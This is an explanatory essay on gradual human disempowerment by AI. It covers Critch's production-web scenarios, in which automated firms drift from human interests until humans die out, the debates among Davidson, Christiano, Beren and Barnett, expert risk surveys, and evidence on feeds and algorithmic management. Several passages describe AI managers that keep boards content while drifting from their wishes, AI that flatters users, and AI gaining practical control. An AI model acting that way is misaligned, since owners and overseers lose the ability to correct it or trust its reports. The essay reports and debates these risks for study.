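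People outside the web are happy at first, because it sells them many goods very cheaply. Its firms roughly aim to maximise production, but they actually follow opaque software parameters that developers tuned in the early years of the boom. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them satisfied. Competition lawsuits also fail, because they depend on showing harm to consumers and prices are low.

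By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer need to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then gives two variations of the story, and all three versions end with human extinction. In the second, the software replaces engineers first, and a company extends it to management only later. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how their business benefits society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs or lose importance. Some people ask governments to shut the web down, but that would mean a civil war against the companies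 and everyone who relies on them.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is agent-agnostic because different people lead at different times, and robust because anyone who wanders off hurries to catch up while the others keep walking. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, as the shared plan does for the friends. A firm gains by replacing whichever workers are expensive, whether managers or engineers, and a slow bank loses customers to faster ones. The order of replacement affects who loses a job first, but firms still move toward replacing people.

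Fixing or closing one company may prevent little if a rival takes over its role. Critch suggests that changing the whole group's plan can be easier than holding back one member, just as it can be easier to change a group's dinner plans than to keep one friend from going along. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure and design more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. He also thinks it useful to make individual AI systems strongly averse to harming people, and sees the two approaches as complementary.

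The three stories vary who automates first and how banks and regulators respond, but in all of them machines eventually do every necessary job more cheaply, the web learns to supply itself, and every government falls behind. Critch has shown that the result doesn't depend on the order of events given those assumptions, but not that it would hold without them. He also notes research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects vary by industry.

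The most important assumption is that the web of firms can supply itself. Firms that need income from human customers have a reason to keep those customers alive and reasonably content. They lose that reason once they can sell everything to one another.

### Could an economy run without customers?

In his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy*, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a yacht. A parent buys one of the cars to take a child to football practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with business software. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies.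 Each change raises profit, and by the end what the company makes has nothing to do with what anyone wants.

Alexander raises a strong objection to his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones could sell to companies that sold to people, but however long the chain becomes, it should still end with human demand. He suggests the same holds for ownership, since a fund that invests in other funds is ultimately investing some person's money. This would make humans the "stockholders of last resort", though he puts a question mark after the phrase. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems might in effect own themselves, in which case the chain of ownership would not always end with a person.

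He can think of a few ways the chain might break. A robot maker could trade mining robots to a steel company for steel, and both could keep expanding without any other customers. Something similar happened by accident when two pricing algorithms reacted to each other and raised the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. But that loop only changed a listed price, so it is weak evidence that a loop of mines and factories could sustain itself.

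Small errors could also add up along a chain. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and the nearest consumer, and each layer preserved 99% of what the consumer wanted, only about 37% would be left after all hundred. Alexander mentions a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny signal delays between the two markets. He isn't sure which human need that would serve. This kind of loss doesn't require a complete break, though real companies do correct some errors when their own customers complain.

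Automation would also make companies harder to govern. Regulators today can fine a firm or prosecute its managers, but Alexander imagines a ride-sharing program that takes payment in cryptocurrency and rewards anyone who lends it computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but they would have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop the service. Someone would have to build human values into the software to make such companies behave well, which would turn the political problem of regulation into a technical problem that researchers have not solved.

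Yet Alexander doesn't expect this future. He thinks a superintelligent AI would probably emerge in a laboratory and transform the world before anyone could build an economy around many weaker systems. The ascended economy is his guess at what would follow if AI became very capable but improved gradually.

### How economic power could weaken the checks on it

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could step in before any of this happened. They argue that governments, like companies, are responsive partly because they need people. Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." States need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. The paper cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped to make states more inclusive. A government that wanted productive workers and willing soldiers had a reason to offer schools and votes.

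The closest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, countries whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their rulers depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect. Norway is one counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if citizens built them beforehand. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its people.

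AI could also make rulers less dependent on people's cooperation, which limits even dictators. Police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats the groups they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would have no family or community ties to the protesters. Surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it started. Judges and civil servants also use discretion in applying the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI system to understand them.

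Companies would have the money and the motive to encourage these changes. Firms that develop AI already have an incentive to oppose some regulation. Leggett says companies already buy favourable rules, and if automation increases AI firms' profits, they can spend more on doing so. Politicians may favour these firms even without bribes, because their districts depend on them for jobs and tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence public policy and attitudes to smoking.

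Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments taxed AI profits and shared the money out to replace lost wages, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens who lived on government payments would be subject to the government's leverage and lose the leverage they have from funding it. Duvenaud adds that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could turn politics into a struggle over shares. People who produce nothing could increase their income only by persuading the government to pay them more, which would leave less for others if the budget were fixed. He concedes that they might instead persuade the government to enlarge the total.

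Duvenaud also thinks unemployment would give people more time for protest and governments more reason to suppress it. A state can tolerate occasional road blockades when most people have to be at work the next morning. If 30% or 40% of the population were free all day, he expects the state would either restrict protest or collapse. This is speculation. A large group of angry voters with free time might instead win an election before the government had the means to ignore them. Duvenaud replies that every party would promise to protect human jobs, but competition with other countries would stop the winner from keeping that promise.

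Culture could change as well. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limits the harm an ideology can do, but would no longer do so if AI systems could spread and preserve ideas among themselves. They give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. The persona did little damage, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it, so this is also an example of people correcting such a problem.

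Companies can use their economic power to shape culture by advertising, sponsoring events and buying media outlets. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the largest social media sites belong to companies with heavy investments in AI. A company that sells AI companions gains when people stop finding relationships with AI strange, and if public opinion shifts that way, voters may not ask for limits. Influence between companies, states and culture runs in both directions, however, which weakens this part of the argument. States can break up companies, and a public that turns against an industry can make it hard for that industry to hire. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and claim only that nothing about these connections automatically favours people.

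### How likely do researchers think it is?

Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial without giving a probability, but some others who hold this view have given one. The summary of Duvenaud's interview puts his estimate of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, whether gradual or not. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI after the development of human-level systems and die out as a result, in addition to the other risks he saw from AI. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after. Both numbers are personal judgments that aren't based on a model or a record of similar events.

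*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a broader set of opinions, from 272 experts. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as now, and once assuming that they take practical, affordable precautions.

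The study didn't ask about gradual disempowerment as such. Two of its 24 categories cover parts of the process:

| Category | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing to build and deploy AI) | 16.6% | about 7% |
| Power centralization (AI concentrating wealth and power in a few groups) | 18.0% | about 11% |

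The panel apparently thought that ordinary precautions would help more with racing between AI developers than with concentrated power. One participant wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to profit from it, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means. But a race between developers is only one form of competition, and concentrating power in a few people is different from losing control to machines.

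The category closest to Kulveit and colleagues' concern is loss of human agency and autonomy. It wasn't among the five risks that the panel rated most severe. The panel's estimate of its chance of catastrophe with precautions was between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks were above 5% and only five others were above 10%. One participant gave this category a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with precautions, citing gradual disempowerment and arguing that low-cost controls seldom deal with failures of a whole system.

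An outcome could count as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy, so these percentages are not estimates of extinction. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they may worry more than other experts do. Of those who gave a location, 79% were in Europe or North America. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. In an earlier tournament cited in the study, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

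The study's five-year horizon is also a difficulty. Its questions covered the period to September 2030, when most of the danger Critch describes would only be starting and Duvenaud's comfortable period might not have ended. The study acknowledges that participants may have found it easier to imagine a sudden attack reaching the catastrophic level than a slow social change doing so.

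## The view that owners, customers and governments would stay in charge

People could stay in charge even if machines did nearly all paid work, provided they owned the machines, chose what to buy from them and governed the countries where the machines operate. Pensioners already live much like this, because they produce little but their savings and the law entitle them to some of what others produce. Sceptics of gradual disempowerment accept much of what Kulveit and colleagues say about jobs and wages, but doubt that losing work would make everyone lose their power.

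Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes the most detailed case of this kind. He can imagine all humans losing power even after engineers have solved alignment, meaning that AI reliably does what its users want. But he worries more that a small group of people will take control, or that misaligned AI will seize it. In notes he calls rough, he guesses that all humans losing power after alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

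### Who would receive the income

Davidson's economic argument is mostly accounting. Income goes either to workers or to owners of things such as land, machines and shares. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Machines then take over all the work, and output rises to 1,000. Wages disappear, and because the machines receive no income, all 1,000 units go to their owners. If those owners are people, people still receive all the income. But it is divided very differently among them, because anyone who owns nothing now receives nothing.

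Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might come to own property. Davidson thinks people could cope with that too. Making another copy of an AI takes only more computing power, so competition among copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax away over half of it. He also sees no reason competition would favour AI that owns itself, since an owner who wants to move fast can let an AI make money unsupervised and still keep the money.

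Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation work only while a state enforces them, so people would depend on the state more than they do now. Davidson objected that property already depends on the state completely. But theft would do more damage in a world without wages, because people who lost their savings couldn't earn a living and might go hungry. Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI companies, share out the money, and require people to invest it and spend only the yearly return. The government then wouldn't have to redistribute income every year, although later governments would still have to leave those savings alone.

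Customers would also have some influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce most culture, but Davidson points out that people with money would still decide what to consume. He expects some to fall for manipulative products, as he thinks TikTok's users already do, but others would see them doing badly and copy the people who were doing well. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it has a large influence on demand. He says this influence doesn't take much money, since people in India and Pakistan who earn very little run some of the anonymous accounts that shape right-wing opinion on American Twitter. Davidson thinks the comparison fails because people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But owners already publish clickbait when it is profitable, so human ownership may not protect the audience.

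### Whether leaders would see the danger in time

Davidson's argument that governments would stay in charge relies on only a few people needing to agree. A few countries lead in AI, and he thinks a few dozen people control them and the leading companies. If alignment works, each of these people can ask a truthful and extremely capable AI where current policies will lead. It would warn them if they were about to lose control, and they would then have strong selfish reasons to compete less fiercely.

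Davidson compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When players expect to meet again, each can punish cheating later, which can make cooperation stable. A gradual process would also give people time to study the problem with AI's help. He therefore thinks much of the work on it can wait, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond.

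Carl Shulman, another researcher, had made a similar case against Critch's scenarios in 2021. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion. He argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. These governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than avoiding human extinction. Shulman expected leaders to treat the danger more like nuclear war, which threatens them personally, than like climate change.

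The comparison with nuclear war is strongest as a reply to Critch's story, in which everybody dies. A slow loss of influence that leaves today's leaders rich and safe looks more like climate change. One of Kulveit's co-authors told Davidson that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Each leader who accepted would add to the pressure on the others to do the same.

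Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people control large states and companies. He says the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. If the American government ran on AI systems that served it as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would start to become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Much would depend on whether they could still tell good advice from bad by then.

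### Christiano's question to Critch

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Critch at what point a company aligned with its shareholders would use its resources against them. He argued that such a company could join the production web, Critch's imagined network of automated firms, and automate and trade as fast as the others. But if food or oxygen ran short, it should work as hard to secure them for its shareholders as it does to secure electricity for its factories. An aligned chief executive would also explain the situation to the board. Since the shareholders in Critch's story end up with nothing, Christiano concluded that the AI systems in it must be badly misaligned.

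Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. In his story, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. All the boards would prefer everyone to slow down, but they don't reach an agreement, which competition law makes harder.

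Christiano considered an AI executive clearly misaligned if it kept the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wanted, so he and Critch were partly arguing about what "misalignment" means. They also disagreed about what to work on. Christiano thought the easiest remedy was to make each AI serve its owner properly, while Critch thought researchers could do more good by helping companies and countries bargain.

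Critch and Christiano disagreed most sharply about how much a company loses by caring about people. Critch argued that firms that only want to accumulate resources tend to outcompete firms that also care about other things, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and he saves 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, his share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, his share falls by about a third. Taxes usually transfer far more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

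Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. He described two cultures that both want to preserve those values. A group in one culture that cares mainly about efficient business gains influence and makes that culture more productive, so the other has to copy it to keep up. No single step is big enough to alarm regulators. Christiano asked why the efficient group would outperform people who cared about human welfare but still invested their money. He also doubted that profit-seeking firms in rival countries would cooperate against their own societies, since an American manufacturer gains by keeping its methods from Chinese competitors.

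Christiano makes the stronger case here because he estimates the disadvantage of caring about people, while Critch never estimates the early advantage. But Christiano's argument holds only if each AI serves its owner, which he treats as an unsolved problem. In the same discussion, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. Three years later, he gave a similar outcome a 50% chance.

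Another participant objected that companies aim to raise the value of their shares, which isn't the same as benefiting the people who hold them. A Delaware court's ruling in the Meta case supports this objection, because the court found that directors owe no duty to protect shareholders' other investments. An AI that served a company exactly as the law describes could therefore harm its owners in other parts of their lives, unless the owners told it not to.

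### Why owning capital may not preserve control

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who blogs as Beren, replied to the ownership argument before Davidson made his version of it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) assumes that humanity owns all capital at the start and that the transition is peaceful. He then compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed enormous investments, but the aristocrats still lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Duvenaud made the same comparison in his interview with Wiblin, and added that kings who once held absolute power became figureheads.

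Beren's explanation is partly that capital itself changed. Factories and railways earned much higher returns than farmland, and industrialists who started with little soon overtook the landowners. AI could likewise make computing power, or AI systems themselves, more valuable than most of what people own today.

Investors could try to protect themselves with index funds, which hold shares in many companies, but these funds mostly cover established companies, while much of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from new ones. The most successful newcomers may need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares. Kulveit's side made a similar point to Davidson in their exchange, at a time when most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. One participant replied that the same rules would keep most AI systems from investing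 too. The people with access would then gain at everyone else's expense, which again leads to concentrated power.

Beren also expects some of the gains to go to AI systems. If people lend money at 10% interest to an AI-run business that earns 15% on it, the business keeps the difference and can reinvest it. To capture all the gains, human lenders would have to act as a monopoly and know exactly how much each borrower could pay, which is hardest in new industries that nobody understands well. If people kept 99% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they would own about half of it after 69 rounds. Beren thinks that established owners have usually captured less than half of the value in periods of rapid change. If people kept only half their share each time, they would own less than 1% after seven rounds.

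Beren expects the principal–agent problem between shareholders and managers to get worse when the managers are AI systems that think faster than the shareholders. People might then lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership. Kulveit gives the example of the British tax authority, which collects taxes in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the Middle Ages, even though the king no longer has much say over the taxes or the money.

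The comparison with aristocrats shows how fast old fortunes fall behind, but it is weak evidence about whether machines would end up owning anything, because the wealth aristocrats lost went to other people. If the law doesn't let AI keep property, the gains that today's investors miss will go to human founders. Beren partly accepts this. He wants to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves, and he sees little direct commercial reason to build them. But he worries that companies could still create them by mistake, or by gradually giving AI more autonomy.

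Some readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputed the history as well. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, and another replied that this counts only the families that survived. A third argued that aligned AI would remove the problem with managers. If the industrial revolution had worked that way, aristocrats who owned a third of the capital would also have had a third of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, a commenter objected that English kings did not lose power gradually. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a slow economic decline.

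Beren doesn't expect losing control to make people poor. He thinks they could live far better than today while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero over decades or centuries. He also expects human political power to last longer than economic power, and governments to pass on some of the new wealth.

### A personal AI for everyone

People who own little might still protect their interests if each had a capable AI representing them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives. In a later post, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit says they would help but not be enough, because companies and states would have representatives too, and could afford better ones.

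Someone who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers. But people do the company's thinking, so at any moment its opponent has to outwit only another person. Kulveit expects the opponent to lose if the company uses a far stronger AI than the opponent can afford. AI could also improve companies more than individuals. A company's knowledge is spread across employees who misunderstand one another and pass on incomplete information. Copies of an AI could share everything instantly, while the representatives of millions of individuals would still be pursuing millions of different goals.

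Commenters on the post were more hopeful. One argued that if people share values, their AI representatives could coordinate better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't have all the advantage. Another proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI and let these AIs debate in a kind of giant parliament. Kulveit himself concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. That leaves open whether governments would keep such a commitment once they no longer needed people's work or taxes.

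### Power for a few, or for nobody

Even if Davidson is right, people without capital or political office could still lose their influence. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* argues that even perfectly aligned AI would give enormous power to whoever controls it, because they would need other people less and less. This could produce states that are more stable and more totalitarian than any before. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, almost all humans would be politically disempowered. The guide ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, although it puts takeover by power-seeking AI first.

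For most people, living under a few owners of AI might feel much like living under AI that no human controls. The difference still affects whether the situation could be reversed and what to prevent. A ruling group can split, die out or change its mind, and other people may be able to bargain with it. Rules about who owns AI companies would help against concentrated ownership but might do little if owners had already lost control of their machines.

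Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the view he rejects. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for customers. In his scenario, people buy systems that flatter them and stop asking for unwelcome truths. To stay competitive, they let the AI devote more than 99% of what it produces to its own purposes, and they adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large change unlikely.

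Another critic of Kulveit and colleagues listed conditions that would keep owners informed and in control. AI would have to avoid serious lies, governments would have to withhold strong property rights from AI until they trusted it, and the world would have to avoid a catastrophic war. One of the paper's authors answered that people could still lose a great deal of influence even if these conditions largely held. Companies can do harm without lying, by optimising ruthlessly for something else, and AI could gain decision-making power in practice without gaining legal rights.

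### Whether losing influence would be bad

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI and economics, agrees that people will probably lose relative influence, but questions whether that would be a disaster. In a January 2025 comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he drew the opposite lesson from the aristocracy's decline. Aristocrats lost relative power as the economy grew, but they did not necessarily become worse off individually, and most other people benefited. In a longer version of the argument, he adds that some aristocrats became industrialists and did very well. AI systems may also deserve moral consideration, and if they do, a future where they hold most of the power need not be worse overall.

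Barnett had drawn a related distinction in April 2024, in a comment on the paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He said people might receive less than 1% of world income and still have a high standard of living. He called this outcome acceptable and more or less the default, and objected that the paper also used the word "disempowerment" for much worse outcomes.

One reader asked what people could offer AI in trade if machines did everything better. Barnett answered that people could sell or rent out land, businesses and investments, much as retired people live off their savings. He added that the law could protect people from more powerful AI systems, as it already protects each person from everyone else combined. Someone then asked how law could restrain a superintelligence, given that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have used laws to keep humans out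 of their habitats.

Barnett's comparison with today's law is weaker than it looks. People respect one another's property partly because they all rely on the same law, and AI systems would share that reason only if they relied on that law too. Aristocrats who lost their estates could still take a job or vote, but people in a fully automated economy would have no work to fall back on. His distinction between relative decline and real hardship is still useful. Kulveit and colleagues draw the same distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment, but they regard relative disempowerment as a great loss even if people remain comfortable. Forecasts can't resolve this disagreement because it is about values.

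### Whether people would let it happen

Davidson relies mainly on owners and leaders to notice the danger. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out everyone else. He discusses the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Both describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as profits that buy political influence. He thinks they neglect feedback that slows it down. For example, layoffs could lead to protests, and protests to limits on AI and fewer layoffs.

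Jedlička has historical reasons to expect resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and fortunes depend on AI companies, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

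He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger worker protection and stricter AI law than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. He therefore thinks a uniform and permanent loss of influence worldwide is unlikely.

This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which people just watch, but it doesn't show that people who resisted would win. Jedlička says that the direct effect of the early riots was often short-lived, and his loyalist bloc might defeat its opponents. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. They do discuss revolt, though Jedlička thinks only in passing, and they expect surveillance and automated security forces to contain it. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, while companies still need workers and governments still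 need soldiers. National differences would help only if stricter countries could keep up with the others economically or persuade them to adopt similar rules.

### Where the views part

The three views disagree about four questions that evidence could help to answer.

The effect of profit-seeking algorithms on people's choices so far is a test of both views, because today's companies have human owners and customers. If their software has already overridden what people want on a large scale, the safeguards Davidson relies on are weaker than he thinks. If the harm is modest, or regulators have corrected it, Leggett's claim that the market already escapes human control looks less plausible.

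Christiano's and Davidson's arguments depend on AI staying honest with the people it serves, even when dishonesty is profitable. If telling models to make a profit or training them to win customers makes them deceive customers or owners, competition could spread that behaviour long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

When machines do most of the work, income goes to whoever owns them, according to Davidson's accounting. Beren says people will gradually lose that ownership, or that it will stop giving them control. How much influence people keep through prices and ownership depends on how quickly this happens, whether AI can hold property, and how many people own anything to begin with.

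Writers differ on whether AI companies can hold back when their competitors do not. In Critch's scenario, company boards all want to slow down but can't agree to do it. Davidson and Shulman expect a small number of leaders to reach a deal once they understand the danger.

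## What profit-seeking algorithms have done to people's choices so far

Company software already picks much of what people read, sets some of the prices they pay and supervises part of their work. Much of the evidence about its effects concerns people's welfare rather than their agency. A driver who pays two euros too much for a tank of petrol is worse off but still chooses where to buy it. She also loses agency if nothing she could do, alone or with other drivers, would bring the price down.

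The pursuit of profit may also have little to do with a harm that a profitable company causes. Without seeking profit, a public broadcaster could rank its videos by clicks, and a charity could run a chatbot that flatters lonely people.

### What Twitter's ranking did to the news people saw

In early 2023 Twitter (now X) ordered each user's timeline by predicting which tweets that person would engage with, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how good a proxy engagement was for what users wanted.

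The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by the algorithm, using a browser extension, and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick the most striking results afterwards.

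The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets alone. A standard deviation here measures how much the newest tweets varied, and researchers often call a gap of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The chosen tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side.

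Overall, participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so users were spending more time on a feed whose political tweets they said they wanted less than the newest ones.

Milli and her co-authors also re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by how much that person said they wanted to see them. Anger and partisanship fell. But most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents, and most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that followed people's stated wishes might therefore respect their agency more but do little to improve relations between parties.

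This is a small loss of agency, and Twitter users could reverse it by switching to a newest-first timeline, though many people never change a default. The study measured what the ranking showed people over two weeks, left out advertisements, and did not examine why Twitter ranked tweets as it did. Profit is a plausible reason, since Twitter sold advertising and people who stay longer see more of it.

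Experiments around the 2020 US election give a reason to doubt larger claims about feeds. Andrew Guess and his colleagues changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users, then measured affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own. According to Milli and colleagues, the ranking algorithms in these experiments had no significant effect on it between two weeks and three months after the start. Both results can be right, because Milli's participants rated their feelings straight after each tweet, and a tweet may annoy someone briefly without changing their views months later.

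The experiments changed what some users saw while the rest of the platform stayed the same. If ranking rewards angry posts, writers learn to produce them, and those posts then reach people with newest-first feeds too. Neither the experiments nor Milli's comparison could detect this indirect effect, and its size is unknown.

YouTube's algorithm is probably not to blame for everything people watch there. Critics argued that its recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos. Later studies cited by Milli and her co-authors found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for such material.

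The European Union's Digital Services Act also regulates feeds, requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. This gives Europeans a legal right to the kind of opt-out Twitter offered by choice, but platforms can still show a profiled feed by default.

### Apps that their own users would pay to close

A switch in the settings doesn't help someone who wants to leave an app but whose friends are all on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem among US college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Its experiments put real money at stake to give students a reason to answer truthfully.

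A brief on an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that students would have paid $28 to have everyone in their network, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Yet the same students would have needed $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if everyone else carried on using them. Economists usually value free apps by this second method, which counts both apps as benefiting their users.

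The two TikTok figures are consistent because people are worse off when they are left out. The average user values using TikTok with everyone else $59 more than being the only one without it, but values a world with no TikTok $28 more than using it with everyone else. Being the only one without TikTok therefore leaves the average user $87 worse off than if nobody had it. The usual measure counts users' wish to avoid that loss as a benefit of the app.

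According to the early brief, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the apps existed. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter article on the 2024 version, gives 60% and 46%. The published paper keeps the main result, that the apps have a positive value by the usual measure but a negative one after allowing for harm to non-users. The results are averages for American students, who may feel more pressure to be on the apps than older people. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* likewise limits the finding to "at least" the students in the experiment.

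This is better evidence of lost agency than the Twitter audit, because the students disliked the outcome and none of them could change it alone. A student who deleted TikTok couldn't make her friends delete it too. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the students had a shared aim but no means of acting on it together.

Profit's role is harder to judge, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the company's incentives from that of the app's popularity. The trap comes from the app's popularity, and a non-profit messaging service that everyone used could create the same one. But a company that earns money from every user who stays has a reason to make life harder for people who aren't on the app, and no reason to help users leave together.

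Governments can help people leave a platform together. Since December 2025, Australian law has required the large platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law covers younger people than the students in the experiment, and teenagers can try to evade it. But Australia is attempting what those students said they would pay for, because children who leave under the law do so along with their classmates.

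### Software that manages workers

Employees depend on their employer for an income, so they can't leave as easily as a customer or user can. Software that supervises them could therefore take away more of their choices. Algorithmic management means using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, for example by setting shifts, timing tasks or scoring calls.

The best official figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on telephone interviews with 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries in 2024. It reports that 90% of American firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 79% of firms across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% of Japanese firms. The gap is even wider in how many tools firms use. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76% of American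 managers work for firms with ten or more of the 15 tools in the survey, while European firms most often have three to five.

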